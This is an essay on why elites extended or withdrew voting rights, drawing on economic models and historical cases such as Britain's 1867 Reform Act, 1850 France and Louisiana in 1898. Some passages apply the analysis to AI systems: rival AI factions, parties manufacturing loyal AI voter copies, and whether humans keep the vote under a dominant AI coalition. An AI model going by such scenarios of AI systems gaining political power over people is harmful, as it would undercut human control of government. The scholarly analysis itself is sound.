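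Factory owners also face a commitment problem, because they can rely on a government's promise not to seize their property only if they help make the laws. Lizzeri and Persico describe a related model by the economists Fleck and Hanssen, in which farmers invest too little in their land because a dictator might take the proceeds. Sharing power removes that fear, so the land produces more. Fleck and Hanssen argue that democracy was more likely to emerge in the parts of ancient Greece where farming needed heavier investment.

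Lizzeri and Persico doubt that this idea explains much about early nineteenth-century England, where the landed aristocracy resisted reform and the urban and industrial elite wanted it. But Ansell and Samuels would expect this division, with the newly rich seeking a share of power and the old elite trying to exclude them. Their account fits the Act of 1832, which created seats for industrial towns, quite well, but it doesn't fit the Act of 1867, because a manufacturer who wanted to protect his factory had no obvious reason to give his labourers the vote.

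### The Reform Act of 1867

The 1867 Act is the usual test case for theories of rivalry because a Conservative minority government passed it. In 1866 Russell, by then the Liberal prime minister, proposed to relax the property rules for voting. The Conservatives, whom Benjamin Disraeli led in the Commons, joined with right-wing Liberals to defeat the bill, and the government fell. Lord Derby then formed a Conservative government with 290 seats against 360. Disraeli introduced a bill less generous than the Liberal one. When he realised it would not pass, he switched to a measure more radical than the one he had helped to defeat, and a mixed group of Liberals gave him the votes to carry it. Lord Cranborne, a senior minister, resigned over the issue.

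In the boroughs (town constituencies), the Act gave the vote to every man over 21 who had occupied a home for a year, and to lodgers who paid at least £10 a year. Berlinski and Dewan (2010), in *Did the Extension of the Franchise Increase the Liberal Vote*, use wage and rent records to work out who gained the vote. The new voters included unskilled men such as bricklayers' labourers, whose households paid little more than £6 a year in rent. In all, the Act added more than a million voters. The Liberals comfortably won the 1868 general election.

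Acemoglu and Robinson count this defeat as evidence against the idea that Disraeli was seeking votes, though they admit that he could have sought them and failed. Conservative support was concentrated in the rural counties, yet the Act increased the electorate by only 45 per cent there, compared with 145 per cent in the boroughs. In their view, this effectively ensured that the Conservatives would lose. From 1859 to 1865, Derby and the Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had also colluded to keep the suffrage from coming up in Parliament, which they would probably not have done if their parties had been seeking new voters.

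On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, popular pressure then made both parties regard reform as inevitable, and they fought over its terms. Disraeli's one clear success was to limit the number of seats that moved from the counties to the boroughs. Collier, quoted by Llavador and Oxoby, likewise writes that once reform was on the British agenda, "the parties competed for the ability to shape it". In Sweden, too, a Liberal government fell in 1906 after failing to pass universal male suffrage, and the Conservatives passed their own version the next year. Their version kept a taxpayers' franchise for one of the two chambers.

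The best reply comes from Berlinski and Dewan, who tested whether the new voters helped the Liberals. They studied 113 boroughs that kept the same boundaries and number of seats. The register of voters hardly grew in some of these boroughs and grew several times over in others. The Liberals did not gain most where the register grew most, as they should have if the new voters had favoured them. Where the electorate doubled, the Liberal share of seats fell by about 4 per cent and the Liberal share of the vote rose by about 4 per cent, neither change statistically distinguishable from zero. The boroughs with the most new voters had more Liberal candidates and fewer uncontested seats, but the party was no more successful there. Berlinski and Dewan conclude that the reform did not cause the Liberal victory.

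If they are right, a Conservative in 1867 could have expected that the new voters would not harm his party. He also had little to lose in these boroughs, where the Liberals had won an average of 73 per cent of the seats in 1865. Some historians think that Disraeli had already given up on the safest Liberal towns. None of this proves that the Conservatives were seeking votes, and the new voters did not help their party either. Because the method compares boroughs with one another, it would also miss any effect that was the same everywhere. For example, the Liberals might have responded to workers gaining the vote with a programme that appealed to old and new voters across the country.

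Rohner and Saia, in *Ballot or Bullet*, compare cities in a similar way and find that the 1867 extension reduced unrest where it enfranchised more people. They attribute this mainly to faster local economic growth. Either a successful concession to a restless population or the better town government that Lizzeri and Persico describe would produce this result.

Acemoglu and Robinson are probably right that rivalry alone did not put reform on the agenda in 1867. But their distinction between the fact of reform and its terms understates the importance of the terms, which decided whether hundreds of thousands of men could vote. The Liberal bill of 1866 and Disraeli's first bill would both have given the vote to fewer people than the act that passed. Disraeli came to accept the wider terms because he led a minority, needed Liberal votes and did not want the Liberals to pass a reform of their own.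 The Hyde Park riots of July 1866 can't fully account for the change, since his first, narrower bill also came after them. But there were further clashes in the park in 1867, so fear may have had some influence on the terms too.

### What rivalry needs in order to work

Each of the four mechanisms requires an elite that is divided over something it cares about. Having two parties is not enough, since Palmerston and Derby led opposing parties but agreed to leave the suffrage alone.

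The outsiders must also have something to offer. Usually this is their votes, which are most valuable when the outsiders are *pivotal*, meaning they can change which side wins by joining or leaving it. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, it is their number, which makes bribing voters too expensive. For Ansell and Samuels, it is wealth that they might otherwise hide or never create. But a group large enough to outvote both factions is a danger to each of them, so larger groups do not always have more to offer. Lizzeri and Persico cite a finding that American states with a smaller proportion of women gave women the vote earlier.

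Finally, this support has to count in a contest for power. Extra votes are worth little to the winner of an election if the loser can call in the army and stay in office, and a faction that can't lose has no use for them.

In Lizzeri and Persico's model, outsiders can gain the vote even though they have no power over the elite. So a group too weak to revolt could get the vote if the factions above it were evenly matched and competed by counting votes, whether those factions were Victorian parties or rival AI systems. Ansell and Samuels's rising groups are a partial exception because they can withhold investment, which gives them some power.

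### Voters that a party can manufacture or predict

In all of these models, the outsiders already exist and the elite only decides whether to admit them. But a company can run as many copies of an AI system as it can afford. None of the four accounts covers this possibility, so any claim about its effects is an inference.

The limit on how many outsiders a party wants to admit could disappear if the outsiders were AI copies that wanted exactly what the party's members wanted. In the example with 30 landowners and 40 factory owners, the factory owners' party stops at 30 workers because the workers have wishes of their own. It would have no such reason to stop adding copies. The landowners' party could respond by adding its own copies, and everyone else's votes would count for less and less. The new peers that the king agreed to create in 1832 would have been a small version of this.

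If both factions foresaw such a race, they would both gain from banning manufactured voters, much as Palmerston and Derby both gained from avoiding the subject of voting reform. The ban would last only while each side trusted the other to keep it. A faction that expected to lose the next election anyway would be tempted to break it.

Manufactured voters could also undo the benefit that Lizzeri and Persico describe. A wider franchise makes bribery expensive because a party has to pay each voter separately. Suppose all 50 new voters in the town with no sewer followed the instructions of one of the original 50. A party could then win by satisfying that one person, who would control 51 of the 100 votes.

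Extending the vote is also harder when everyone can predict how the newcomers will vote. In 1867 nobody knew how unskilled workers would vote, so members of both parties could support the same bill in the hope of winning them over. If the result had been predictable, the side that stood to lose would have had good reason to oppose the bill. Extensions would then pass mainly when the side that stood to gain could pass them alone, and that side would admit only the people who suited it. Disraeli could not be this selective, because a rule about householders let in supporters of both parties. A government that could test in advance how each AI system would vote might choose one by one which systems to admit.

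The next government could then use the same predictions to remove these voters from the electorate. Llavador and Oxoby describe how Canada's Conservatives restricted the franchise in 1885 to keep out immigrants and settlers from the United States, who tended to favour closer ties with that country. The Liberals reversed much of the law in 1898, after coming to power.

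## Historical evidence on revolt, war, labour and changed values

Fear of revolt and party rivalry can each explain the Reform Act of 1867, and studying that Act more closely probably won't settle which mattered more. Economists and political scientists have therefore compared many reforms, or many places during a single reform. The revolt theory is hard to test this way because when an elite gives in to a threat in time, there is no revolution to count. Researchers can count riots instead, but a failed harvest might cause riots and also weaken a government in other ways, so reform could follow riots without being caused by them.

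### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoid this problem by measuring the threat a country faced using only revolutions in other countries. They list 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, use the 16 largest in their main tests, and ask whether other countries then extended the vote. For example, when Parisians overthrew their king in February 1848, the king of Denmark and his subjects both learned something about what Danes might do. In March he promised reform to the crowds outside his palace.

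Their main sample has 12 Western European countries. One additional revolution elsewhere raised the share of men with the vote by almost two percentage points and raised the odds of a major reform that year by 75 per cent. Such reforms were rare. If a country had a 3 per cent chance of one in a normal year, an additional revolution elsewhere would have raised that chance to just over 5 per cent. Aidt and Jensen also give a long-run effect of about 30 percentage points, but this assumes one extra revolution in Europe every year indefinitely. In their equation, the effect of a single revolution fades by 6 or 7 per cent a year.

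The effect also weakened with distance. By their estimates, a revolution 300 kilometres from a country's capital raised the share of men with the vote by about 2.8 percentage points, one at 1,000 kilometres by 1.5, and one at 1,800 kilometres had no effect. A slump or a famous book that reached all of Europe at once should not produce this pattern.

News of a revolution in a neighbouring country spreads ideas as well as fear. Aidt and Jensen try to separate the two by counting some 370 liberal and radical writers according to where they lived each year. Having more of these writers, at home or in exile, had no effect that they could distinguish from zero, and the effect of revolutions remained. This is some evidence that fear mattered more than ideas, but the number of writers in a country is a crude measure of what its legislators believed.

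A bigger worry is that revolutions came in waves, in 1820, 1830, 1848 and the years around 1917. When Aidt and Jensen allow for anything that affected all 12 countries in a given year, the estimated effect shrinks a little and becomes less certain. They also accept that a revolution abroad may have worked by giving reformers inside the elite an argument to use against their colleagues, in which case revolt and rivalry within the elite are parts of one explanation.

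Aidt and Jensen find that revolutions abroad had less effect on voting rights in more unequal countries. This goes against the simplest revolt model, in which greater inequality makes an elite more likely to extend the vote. The finding makes sense if the elite can use force instead, since a wider vote costs the rich more in unequal countries. But the result is fragile because income inequality varied little among the countries with usable figures.

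### Riots near home

Comparing places within one country avoids many of these problems. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck study the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm labourers rose up against low pay and poor conditions. The riots fell between two general elections held under the same rules, so Aidt and Franck could test whether constituencies close to the riots became more likely to elect supporters of reform.

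Aidt and Franck estimate that without the riots, the Whigs and Radicals would not have won a majority in 1831 and the reform bill would probably have failed. The riots' effect on the election was strongest where voters had some independence, and weak or absent where a local landowner in effect chose the member. To rule out the possibility that riots broke out in places already turning towards reform, Aidt and Franck use the fact that the riots spread along the roads, so a constituency could be exposed simply because of its location. But roads also carried newspapers and speakers, so the method may not completely isolate the effect of fear.

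Unrest in the countryside did not sway the Commons vote of March 1831, but Aidt and Franck find that petitions, meetings and peaceful demonstrations did. So it was mainly existing voters who responded to violence, whereas in the model a government decides what to concede. Some of those voters may have sympathised with the labourers rather than feared them.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report a similar test for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. They use droughts to predict riots and find that drought-induced riots raised the chance of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. A drought can also deplete a government's funds, so some of the effect may not come from riots.

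The economist Roger Congleton objects that governments nearly always passed liberal reforms under the existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations achieved nothing. The first point is weak, because a parliament that fears revolt will also pass reforms in the usual way, as Britain's did in 1832. The second matters more, because a failed demonstration fits the revolt theory only if the elite had good reason to think it harmless, and historians can rarely show this without relying on the fact that it failed.

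Investors' reactions are further evidence against the theory. Aidt and Franck cite a study of the London stock market by Turner and Zhan, who found that share prices reacted badly to the reform bill of 1867. Shareholders who thought the bill was saving them from revolution should have been pleased. But they might still have expected higher taxes or believed that a smaller concession would have been enough.

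### Frequent unrest in Russia

These tests show that unrest tends to bring reform, which many theories predict. The revolt model also predicts, more surprisingly, that a constant threat wins fewer political concessions than an occasional one. Dower, Finkel and colleagues tested this in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018).

In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, the Russian government created elected district assemblies called zemstvos. It divided each assembly's seats among landowners, townspeople and peasant villages, and the peasants' share varied by district. Dower and colleagues compared this share with how often peasant unrest had occurred in the preceding decade. Records of unrest are incomplete, so they corrected for the gaps using two factors that made unrest more likely, a history of serfdom and religious division.

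In Russia, peasants received fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent. This is the best evidence for the model's oddest claim, that frequent unrest leads to less representation. It need not conflict with the results from Western Europe. The model predicts concessions in response to a temporary danger, such as a revolution in a neighbouring country or a sudden wave of riots, whereas the Russian figures measure how often unrest occurred in a district over many years.

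The evidence supported the rest of the model less well, because later redistribution in these districts did not follow the pattern expected if seats guaranteed future payments. The main result also has a simpler explanation. Districts with many former serfs had powerful landlords, who may have kept the peasants' share of seats down because they disliked sharing local government with people who had recently attacked their property. A seat in a zemstvo also gave peasants much less power than control of national taxes would have.

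### Reading the cases one by one

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* (2009) extends the comparison to the whole world, from the first representative institutions onwards. He finds that poorer classes gained the vote because of revolutionary threats, while women seem to have gained it because of electoral calculation.

Researchers who read the history of each case find much less support for the revolt theory. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 episodes of democratisation since 1800 and judged how well each theory fitted. Three explanations each fitted about 5 per cent of episodes: giving the poor power in order to guarantee redistribution, recruiting voters for a party, and rewarding citizens for fighting. Lizzeri and Persico's argument about patronage fitted 2 per cent, and a compromise between deadlocked groups fitted 16 per cent. Treisman also cites Art (2012), which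 found significant evidence in only two of 16 Western cases that fear of revolution prompted a wider franchise.

These figures differ from the statistical results largely because the researchers set different conditions for counting a case in favour of the revolt theory. Treisman agrees with Przeworski that popular unrest usually came first, since it preceded more than three-quarters of his episodes. But he also requires that the protesters made economic demands, the poor gained the vote, redistribution then increased, the protests ended and the reform was not soon reversed. Few cases meet all these conditions. Belgium in 1848 and Sweden in 1917 to 1919 probably do, and South Africa in 1994 fits best.

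Treisman's own explanation is that rulers make mistakes. He judges that a ruler's mistake probably contributed to 67 to 85 per cent of the episodes, depending on the definition of democratisation. Some rulers called elections they were sure of winning, and others started wars they lost. Louis-Philippe of France refused in 1848 to add even fifty thousand voters, saying "I cannot part with my majority", and soon lost his throne.

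These percentages are probably too high. Treisman counts a choice as a mistake if a feasible alternative would have been better for the ruler, even if the choice was sensible given what the ruler knew. Almost anyone who loses power will have made at least one such choice. He also looks only at cases that ended in democracy, so we can't tell how often rulers made similar mistakes and survived. He recognises this limit and makes no general causal claim.

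Even so, his evidence weakens any theory in which the elite sees the danger clearly and chooses the response that loses it the least. Aidt and Jensen's version of the revolt model already relaxes that assumption, because neither side in it knows whether a revolt would succeed. An elite that underestimates the danger will concede too late. This explains why the revolt theory fails in Louis-Philippe's case, but it also means we can no longer use the theory to predict when a ruler will share power.

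### Votes for soldiers

A ruler who needs a mass army depends on ordinary people, and may have to offer them something for their service. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, distinguish two ways conscription could lead to voting rights. Men may accept the duty to risk their lives in exchange for a say in government, or rulers may grant the vote because conscription has armed and trained large numbers of men who might revolt.

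If governments extend the vote in exchange for military service, they should do so during a war, when the sacrifice is greatest, and the reform should benefit the men who serve. If they extend it because they fear revolt, the threat should peak just after a war, when armed men come home, and should lead to wider democratic reform.

Ingesson and colleagues tested this on countries where some men still lacked the vote, using 1,371 country-years that included 47 extensions of male suffrage. A country without conscription had about a 1.5 per cent chance of extending male suffrage in a given year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime. Conscription had no such effect on women's suffrage, and it did not make a change to democracy more likely, even just after a war. These results favour the exchange explanation over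 the threat explanation.

Canada in 1917 is the clearest example of the exchange. The government needed conscripts for an unpopular war, and it gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including nurses, Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. The German example from Ingesson and colleagues is less convincing. They link universal male suffrage to the war with France in 1870 and 1871, but Bismarck had already introduced it in the North German Confederation in 1867. He may still have been exchanging votes for military service, since this was a year after a war with Austria, but his hope of winning rural votes would explain it equally well.

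Other tests give the military account weaker support. Aidt and Jensen find that being at war raised the share of men with the vote by three or four percentage points, but they find no reliable effect on the timing of reforms. Przeworski, according to Treisman, found little or no statistical evidence that elites extended the vote to motivate soldiers. These researchers looked at war in general, whereas Ingesson and colleagues find an effect only where war and conscription coincide. The difference could be real, or it could come from the small number of extensions that occurred under both conditions.

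War can also bring democracy without any bargain. Argentina's generals lost the Falklands War in 1982 and their authority with it, and the United States imposed a democratic constitution on occupied Japan. But rulers would trade the vote for military service only if they needed people to fight willingly and had no good substitute for them, and automated armies would be such a substitute.

### Votes for settlers

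The economic historians Engerman and Sokoloff argue in *The Evolution of Suffrage Institutions in the New World* (2005) that places short of workers may offer political rights to attract them. New states on the American frontier wanted settlers, and most joined the Union without a property qualification for white men, while Virginia kept one until the early 1850s. Several Midwestern states even let immigrants vote before they became citizens, if they had declared that they intended to. During the Civil War the same declaration made them liable for conscription, so this example also fits the military-service explanation.

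The pattern is clear, but nobody has tested the labour-competition explanation as thoroughly as the revolt theory. Land was cheap on the frontier, so a property rule would have excluded fewer men there. A new state also had no established elite with a monopoly to protect. Either fact could explain the early reforms without any competition for labour.

Racial restrictions limited who was offered the vote. *Racial Restrictions on Voting* (Dharmapala 2024) records whether 131 mostly English-speaking settler colonies, states and territories restricted voting by race between 1730 and 2000. British law by default set no racial limits on voting. Ignatius Sancho, who was born on a slave ship and later owned a grocery in Westminster, voted in a parliamentary election in 1774.

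Racial restrictions on voting became more common when settlers gained control of their own laws. Dharmapala estimates that American independence raised the probability of a racial restriction by about 30 percentage points, compared with the British colonies in the Americas that stayed loyal. Across all the places he studies, independence raised it by about 60 percentage points within ten years, though the estimate is smaller when he includes only places that changed status during the period. He finds no sign that settlers adopted racial restrictions to replace property qualifications they had abolished.

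Settler economies depended heavily on the labour of people they kept from voting. Enslaved workers could not go elsewhere if the terms were bad, and neither, in practice, could many of their descendants. Demand for labour therefore seems to produce political rights only for workers who are free to refuse the offer. (This is an inference from Dharmapala's results, which he does not present as a test of the labour account.)

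When the vote was extended to people of other races, the decisive actor was often a distant government that overruled a local elite to which it did not answer. Dharmapala finds this pattern in the British Caribbean around 1830, and in the United States after the Civil War and again in the 1960s, though protest from below also mattered. He doubts that the distant government was always more egalitarian, since it may just have had less to lose from extending the vote.

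### Votes for women

Women's suffrage roughly doubled the electorate in many countries. Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, observe that women neither won the vote by force nor received it because men feared imminent unrest. They regard this as hard to reconcile with the leading economic theories.

The revolt theory could explain some of the timing of women's suffrage, because many women got the vote during upheavals that other people had caused. Russian women gained it in 1917 and German women in 1918, as their monarchies collapsed. But a government that only wanted to calm rebellious workers and soldiers could have given votes to men alone, and New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without any such crisis. Violence by British suffragettes is weaker evidence for the theory. They committed arson and other violence before 1914, but burning empty buildings did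 not threaten to take over the state, and they stopped when war broke out and got the vote in 1918.

Another common explanation is women's war work, which Ingesson and colleagues call the main reason British women gained the vote in 1918. Yet the 1918 Act left out women under 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories. French women also kept factories running during the First World War, but they did not gain the vote until a decree in 1944.

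Men may have had their own economic reasons to extend women's rights. Doepke and Tertilt's *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009) starts from the fact that married women gained property rights well before they gained the vote. In England they gained these rights mainly through Acts that an all-male Parliament passed in 1870 and 1882. In the paper's model, a man wants his own wife to have no rights, because that gives him more power at home, but he wants other men's wives to have them for his children's sake. He cares how his sons-in-law treat his daughters. He also wants his children to marry educated people, and mothers with more power make sure their children get more education.

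When education matters little for earnings, the first motive is stronger and men keep all the power. As industry makes education more valuable, men gain more from having better-educated children and in-laws, and at some point most men prefer a law that gives rights to all wives, including their own. This explains how a group could gain rights with no power to demand them, but it covers only private-law rights, and extending it to the vote requires an argument that the model doesn't supply. It also depends on the rulers having daughters in the excluded group, and landowners rarely had daughters who were farm labourers.

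Competition between parties is a better-supported explanation for the extension of the vote itself. In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele compares Britain, France and the United States and argues that politicians supported women's suffrage when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for them. Organised movements mattered because they gave politicians evidence about what women wanted and could help bring the new voters to the polls.

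Many British Liberals feared that a law giving votes only to women with property would help the Conservatives. In 1912 the largest suffragist organisation began to raise money and campaign for Labour candidates, which gave the Liberals a reason to reconsider. In France the Radicals, who were hostile to the Catholic Church, expected women to vote as their priests advised. The lower house approved women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate, where the Radicals were strong, rejected it in 1922.

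Teele's account is consistent with Przeworski's statistics, and it explains why women in similar societies got the vote decades apart. It is weaker at explaining why women's suffrage became a practical question when it did. Parties in Britain had competed hard for votes since at least the 1860s, and most of them saw no opportunity in giving women the vote.

A shortage of women may also have helped, since American states with proportionally fewer women gave them the vote earlier. Wyoming Territory, where men outnumbered women several times over, did so in 1869. Men there may have hoped to attract more women, which would be a version of the settlers' account, or they may have seen little risk in so few new voters. Both explanations predict earlier reform where women were scarce, so we can't use that pattern to tell which is right.

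### Changed values

The most obvious explanation for women's suffrage is that men changed their minds about whether women should vote. Social scientists are often suspicious of this kind of explanation, with some reason. People tend to come to see a reform as just at about the time it starts to benefit them, and a historian whose only evidence of a change in values is that the reform passed can't use that change to explain the reform.

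The timing of reforms is also an objection to explaining them by changed values. The ideas were available long before the laws. The Chartists demanded votes for all men in 1838. In 1867 John Stuart Mill asked the House of Commons to give women the vote and lost by 196 votes to 73, half a century before Parliament agreed. If values changed gradually, reforms should also have been spread fairly evenly over the century, but they bunched around 1848 and 1918.

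Gradual changes in opinion can produce sudden changes in law, so this objection is weaker than it looks. If support among legislators rises from 45 to 55 per cent, a bill that would have failed passes. Switzerland is a nearly clean example. Two-thirds of the men who voted in a 1959 referendum rejected women's suffrage in national elections, and two-thirds approved it in 1971, with no war or threatened revolution in between. Women's organisations had campaigned hard, and the government had embarrassed itself by proposing to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage. But the proposal was embarrassing only because views about what was acceptable had changed.

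Many countries extended the vote in the same few years, which shows that changed values were seldom the whole cause. War and revolution are the obvious candidates to explain the timing. Changed values may have determined who gained the vote when a crisis came.

Ideas about who belongs to the political community can also influence whom reformers seek to enfranchise. *Redefining the Nation* criticises the view that these ideas are just a by-product of other forces. It cites the historian Keith McClelland's argument that a new image of the "respectable and independent" working man led reformers to give up the Chartists' demand for manhood suffrage and ask for votes for male householders. This change is hard to explain with a theory based only on threats, because lodgers were as able to riot as householders.

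The best way to separate values from interests is to look at politicians for whom the two conflicted. Castillo does this for the years before the Second World War in *Motivation Alignment, Historical Cleavages, and Women’s Suffrage in Latin America*. She argues that reform needed politicians who believed women's votes would help them and who were also willing to accept the change in relations between men and women. In most Latin American countries, divisions over class and religion set these motives against each other, and politicians blocked the reform. If she is right, values were a condition for reform that interests could not replace, since parties would not extend the vote against their principles even to gain votes, nor act on those principles when they expected to lose votes by it.

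### Which causes fit which groups

The evidence doesn't support a single explanation for all these groups.

| Excluded group | Cause with the best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer men | Fear of revolt, often working through divisions in the elite | Few cases show the whole bargain that the model describes |
| Men liable for conscription | An exchange for service in wartime | Rests on 47 extensions, and broader tests find little |
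| Settlers whom a region wanted | Competition for labour | Cheap land could explain the same pattern |
| Women | Party competition and organised movements, once enough men accepted the idea | Values and interests are hard to measure separately |
| People excluded by race | Pressure from a government that the local elite did not control | Evidence comes mostly from the British Empire and the United States |

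Fear of revolt is the most tested explanation for extending the vote, and it is rightly the leading one for class-based reforms in Europe. It does not explain well why other groups gained the vote. Women gained it without being able to overthrow a government, so a group's weakness does not by itself show that it will stay excluded.

History provides too few independent cases to establish a general law of franchise extension. Aidt and Jensen have more than a century of annual data, but only 12 countries in their main sample and about four waves of revolution. Their tests of timing also suggest that countries were more likely to reform when their neighbours did, which would make the 12 countries less independent as evidence. For much the same reason, Dharmapala groups his 131 jurisdictions into five regions when he calculates how certain his results are. The Russian and British tests are more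 precise, but each concerns one reform in one country.

In every example here, the elite needed something from the people it excluded, such as their work, taxes, service in war or cooperation at home. The data can show whether greater need made reform more likely, but they include no elite that needed nothing from those people. Any prediction about such an elite has to come from theory, even if more cases of the same kind are added.

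## When voting rights are taken away or survive without force behind them

Whether humans would keep their votes under a dominant AI coalition depends partly on how secure the vote is once people have it. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model doesn't address this question because it treats the vote as permanent. But France and the American South both took the vote away from large numbers of men who had been using it. Other people keep the vote until they die, even though they could never have threatened a government.

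### France from 1848 to the 1870s

In March 1848 France's new republican government gave the vote to all men over 21 who had lived in their commune for six months. In June the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris. By 1850 the conservatives who controlled the National Assembly had less to fear from the Paris crowd, and on 31 May they passed a law that raised the residence requirement to three years, proved mainly by an entry on the tax rolls. A worker who lodged with his employer needed the employer to vouch for him. The Spectator, reporting on the bill in May, described the workers of French towns as "habitually a moving race", so a residence rule was an effective way to exclude them.

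The electoral register shrank from 9.94 million men to 6.71 million, according to *Statistique électorale de la France de 1815 à 1877*, an official summary reprinted in 1881. That loss of 3.2 million is somewhat larger than the 2.8 million that Acemoglu and Robinson give. In Paris, about 60 per cent of voters lost the vote.

No general election took place under the law. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, whom 5.5 million voters had elected president in 1848, asked the Assembly in 1851 to repeal it. In his message, which Dickens Journals Online reproduces, he warned that the exclusion gave the "anarchical party" a pretext for unrest. The Assembly narrowly refused. On 2 December he overthrew the Assembly, restored the old voting rules and held a referendum on his own rule. The register rose back to 9.84 million, and 92 per cent of those who voted approved, though the authorities had printed only "yes"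 ballots. The excluded men got their votes back in under two years, but the legislature they could elect had little control over the government.

Conservatives had another chance to narrow the franchise after Bonaparte's empire fell in 1870. The army crushed the revolutionary Paris Commune in 1871, and *Democratic Exclusion* (Bateman 2013) reports that the conservative majority elected that year spent a great deal of time trying to do so. One of its bills in 1874 would have raised the voting age to 25. The Spectator objected that universal suffrage "can never, in a society devoted to equality, be safely withdrawn". France had withdrawn it in 1850, but this time male suffrage survived.

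Fear of revolt doesn't explain this well, because the most dangerous revolutionaries had just lost. Bateman argues that republicans built a broad coalition around the idea that every male citizen belonged to the political community, and that politicians of all parties then came to treat his right to vote as untouchable. Conservatives may also have remembered who had benefited from the law of 1850, though this is a guess.

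### Louisiana after federal protection ended

After the American Civil War, Congress put most of the defeated southern states under military rule and required them to let Black men vote. Army officers supervised registration, and federal troops and prosecutors gave Black voters some protection from armed groups. The vote gave Black men formal power, but much of the actual power behind it belonged to the federal government. Mississippi voters elected hundreds of Black officeholders in the early 1870s, according to EBSCO's *Mississippi Constitution Disfranchises Black Voters*.

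In 1877 a new president stopped using troops to support the last Republican governments in the South. The Supreme Court had already limited federal power to prosecute private violence, and in 1891 the Senate abandoned a bill for federal supervision of elections. White southern politicians could now be fairly sure that nobody outside the South would stop them from taking away voting rights.

Black men nevertheless stayed on the registers for years. *James Lee Dickey*, a study of a Black leader in Texas, reports that Louisiana still had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 the state adopted a constitution that made everyone register again and pass an educational or property test. By 1900 there were 5,320 registered Black voters, 96 per cent fewer than in 1896. The Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day May 12, 1898* puts the number at about 1,000 in 1904, and 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia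 of Louisiana, gives 598 for 1922.

The new register had 125,437 white voters. Many poor white men would have failed the tests, so the constitution exempted men who had been entitled to vote at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. Black men in Louisiana could not yet vote at that date. This "grandfather clause", reprinted by History Matters, applied only to men who registered before September 1898. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1915, long after those men had registered. The delegates also allocated legislative seats by total population, including people who could no longer vote, which gave white voters in mostly Black parishes extra weight. They put the constitution into force without a popular vote.

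White Democrats could wait until 1898 to take the vote from Black citizens because they were already using fraud and intimidation to make Black votes count for less than their number. But in 1896 an alliance of Populists and Republicans, with many Black supporters, seriously contested the governorship. Rivalry within an elite can help outsiders gain the vote because both sides want their support. It can also cause them to lose the vote if the faction that expects their votes to hurt it controls the rules.

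### How an elite can buy back control

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model an elite that has lost formal power and replaces it with actual power. In each period, a small elite competes with a much larger group of citizens. The elite gains power by spending money on, for example, bribes, control of political parties and armed gangs. The citizens' power depends partly on luck, because they organise better in some periods than in others, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The side with more power decides whether labour laws will hold wages down and whether the next period will be democratic.

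Citizens in the model could also pay for influence, but they don't, because each of the many workers would gain only a little from higher wages. The landowners do pay, because there are few of them and each gains a lot from low wages.

Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more pound would raise their expected gain by only a pound. The prize for winning is the same whether or not the country is a democracy today, so the elite spends enough to have the same chance of winning in both cases, which takes more money under democracy. If democracy adds η to the citizens' power, one pound buys φ units of power and the elite has M members, each member spends an extra η/(φM). With η = 50, φ = 1 and ten landowners, each landowner spends an extra £5, and they get the labour laws they want as often as they did before the citizens had the vote.

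These effects cancel out exactly only under the assumption that the elite's money buys as much power in a democracy as it does otherwise. If it buys less, the elite recovers only part of what it lost.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, making democracy stronger can increase the elite's chance of control. A larger η makes democracy more expensive for the elite and so gives it more reason to escape. If η is large enough, though, a little spending by the elite achieves nothing and democracy can become permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson add that this may depend on what people expect, because for some values the model also allows the older pattern to continue.

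They also consider a case in which overthrowing a constitution takes more power than controlling economic policy. Elections can then continue for a long time while the elite sets the labour laws, an outcome they call captured democracy. With one further assumption about how the citizens' luck varies, the elite sets the labour laws more often under democracy than without it, because it is also spending to try to end democracy.

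The model's main example is the South, where plantations with low-paid workers outlasted slavery by most of a century. Louisiana looks a good deal like a captured democracy from 1877 to 1898, when the formal rules changed as well. In the model's terms, federal troops had reduced the elite's return on money spent on intimidation, and the return rose again when the troops left. But many poor white men in Louisiana supported, or at least didn't resist, the exclusion of Black men who had similar economic interests. The model leaves out this important division because it assumes that all citizens want the same policy.

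### Coups by people who lose from democracy

An elite may also take power back by force. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups by reversing their original commitment problem. The rich sometimes get a temporary chance to seize the state, perhaps during a slump, when they lose less from the disruption. The majority can offer to cut taxes, but the rich know it may raise them again once the danger has passed.

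The earlier numerical example, which is an illustration and does not appear in their paper, shows how little a temporary tax cut may be worth. In it, a rich person has an income of 4 without taxes and 2.8 under democracy. If the majority abolishes the tax for one period only, his income averages 2.92 over time. After a successful coup, it would average 3.6 even if the coup destroyed everything he earned in that period, as long as the elite then stayed in power. Coups are more likely in unequal countries, where the majority has more to gain from taxing the rich. With less inequality, lowering taxes when a coup is a threat can be enough to prevent it.

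In the French coup of 1851, an elected president overthrew a conservative Assembly and gave poorer men their votes back, which doesn't fit the idea that the threat to voters comes from the class that pays the taxes. Marx's *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) gives more importance to control of the state, since the French executive had more than half a million officials who depended on it for a living. Whoever commands the officials and soldiers can threaten voters without belonging to the taxpaying class.

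### How elections help people resist

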